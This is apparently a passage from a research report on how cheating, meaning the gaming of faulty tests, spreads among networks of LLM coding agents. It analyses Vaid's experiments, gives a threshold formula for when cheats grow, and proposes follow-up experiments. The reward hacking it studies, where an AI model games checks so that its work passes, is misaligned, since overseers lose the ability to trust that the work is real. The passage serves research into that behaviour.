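We cannot tell from the study what share of the 10,000 agents would cheat. Multiplying that number by 94% would treat the response to one planted example as if it described a whole collective. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that whether harmful behaviour spreads depends on contacts, repeated exposure and safeguards, so researchers have to estimate the threshold for spread in each deployment.

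The pattern of contacts would strongly affect how a cheat spreads. In one of Vaid's lattices, a single cheat moves one step per round, so it can reach at most 60 other agents in four rounds. The following table applies the same reasoning to 10,000 agents, assuming that every agent copies a cheat as soon as it sees one.

| What each agent sees | Earliest round in which one cheat could reach everyone |
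|---|---|
| A board shared by all 10,000 agents | 1 |
| Six random neighbours | 6 |
| Six neighbours on a lattice | 58 |

If many agents start cheating independently, distance matters much less. Suppose 8% cheat in the first round, roughly the share that cheated without an example in Vaid's networks. The chance that at least one of an agent's six neighbours has cheated is then 39%, whether the lattice has 256 agents or 10,000. A larger lattice of this kind would probably behave like many small ones side by side. But this reasoning fails if the agents share a message board, as those behind the Hugging Face attack did.

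Vaid's tasks also gave cheating an unusual advantage, because honest work could not pass. In most real projects, honest solutions compete with cheats for a place in the shared record. Hu and colleagues derived a condition for when cheats become more common. Suppose each agent reads k accepted submissions. Let θ be the chance that it cheats successfully if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that its work passes if none of them is. When cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of accepted work by about

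R = kθ / u.

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. For example, if agents read five submissions, copy a single cheat 10% of the time and otherwise pass 80% of the time, R is 0.625. On harder tasks that they pass only 20% of the time, R is 2.5. Cheating might therefore spread among the same agents on hard tasks and fade on easy ones. In Vaid's experiments correct programs never passed, so there was almost nothing to dilute the cheats.

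### Experiments that would help most

The most useful next step would be to run more networks, without making them larger. Forty-eight networks of 48 live agents, working for four rounds, would produce 9,216 submissions, about as many as Vaid's 9,167. Researchers could use 24 problems and give each to two networks, one with a planted cheater and one without. This would show how much difference the first cheater makes and how much that difference varies between problems.

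A second experiment would vary the share of problems with a faulty test, for example 1%, 10% and 100%. Agents would then see a realistic mixture of honest and dishonest accepted work. Researchers could first estimate R from individual agents, then check whether cheating grows only where the formula predicts.

To make numerical claims about 10,000 agents, researchers would also need to forecast how larger networks behave. They could adapt the method of Baumann and Starnini, who queried their model 200 times for each combination of contacts and shares. Coding agents cost more to run, but researchers could start with nine combinations, such as zero, one or three cheats among 6, 30 or 150 visible submissions, which would take 1,800 runs at 200 each. They could then record forecasts for networks of 1,000 agents, including some with a shared board, before running them. If the forecasts failed at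 1,000 agents, researchers would have no reason to trust them at 10,000.
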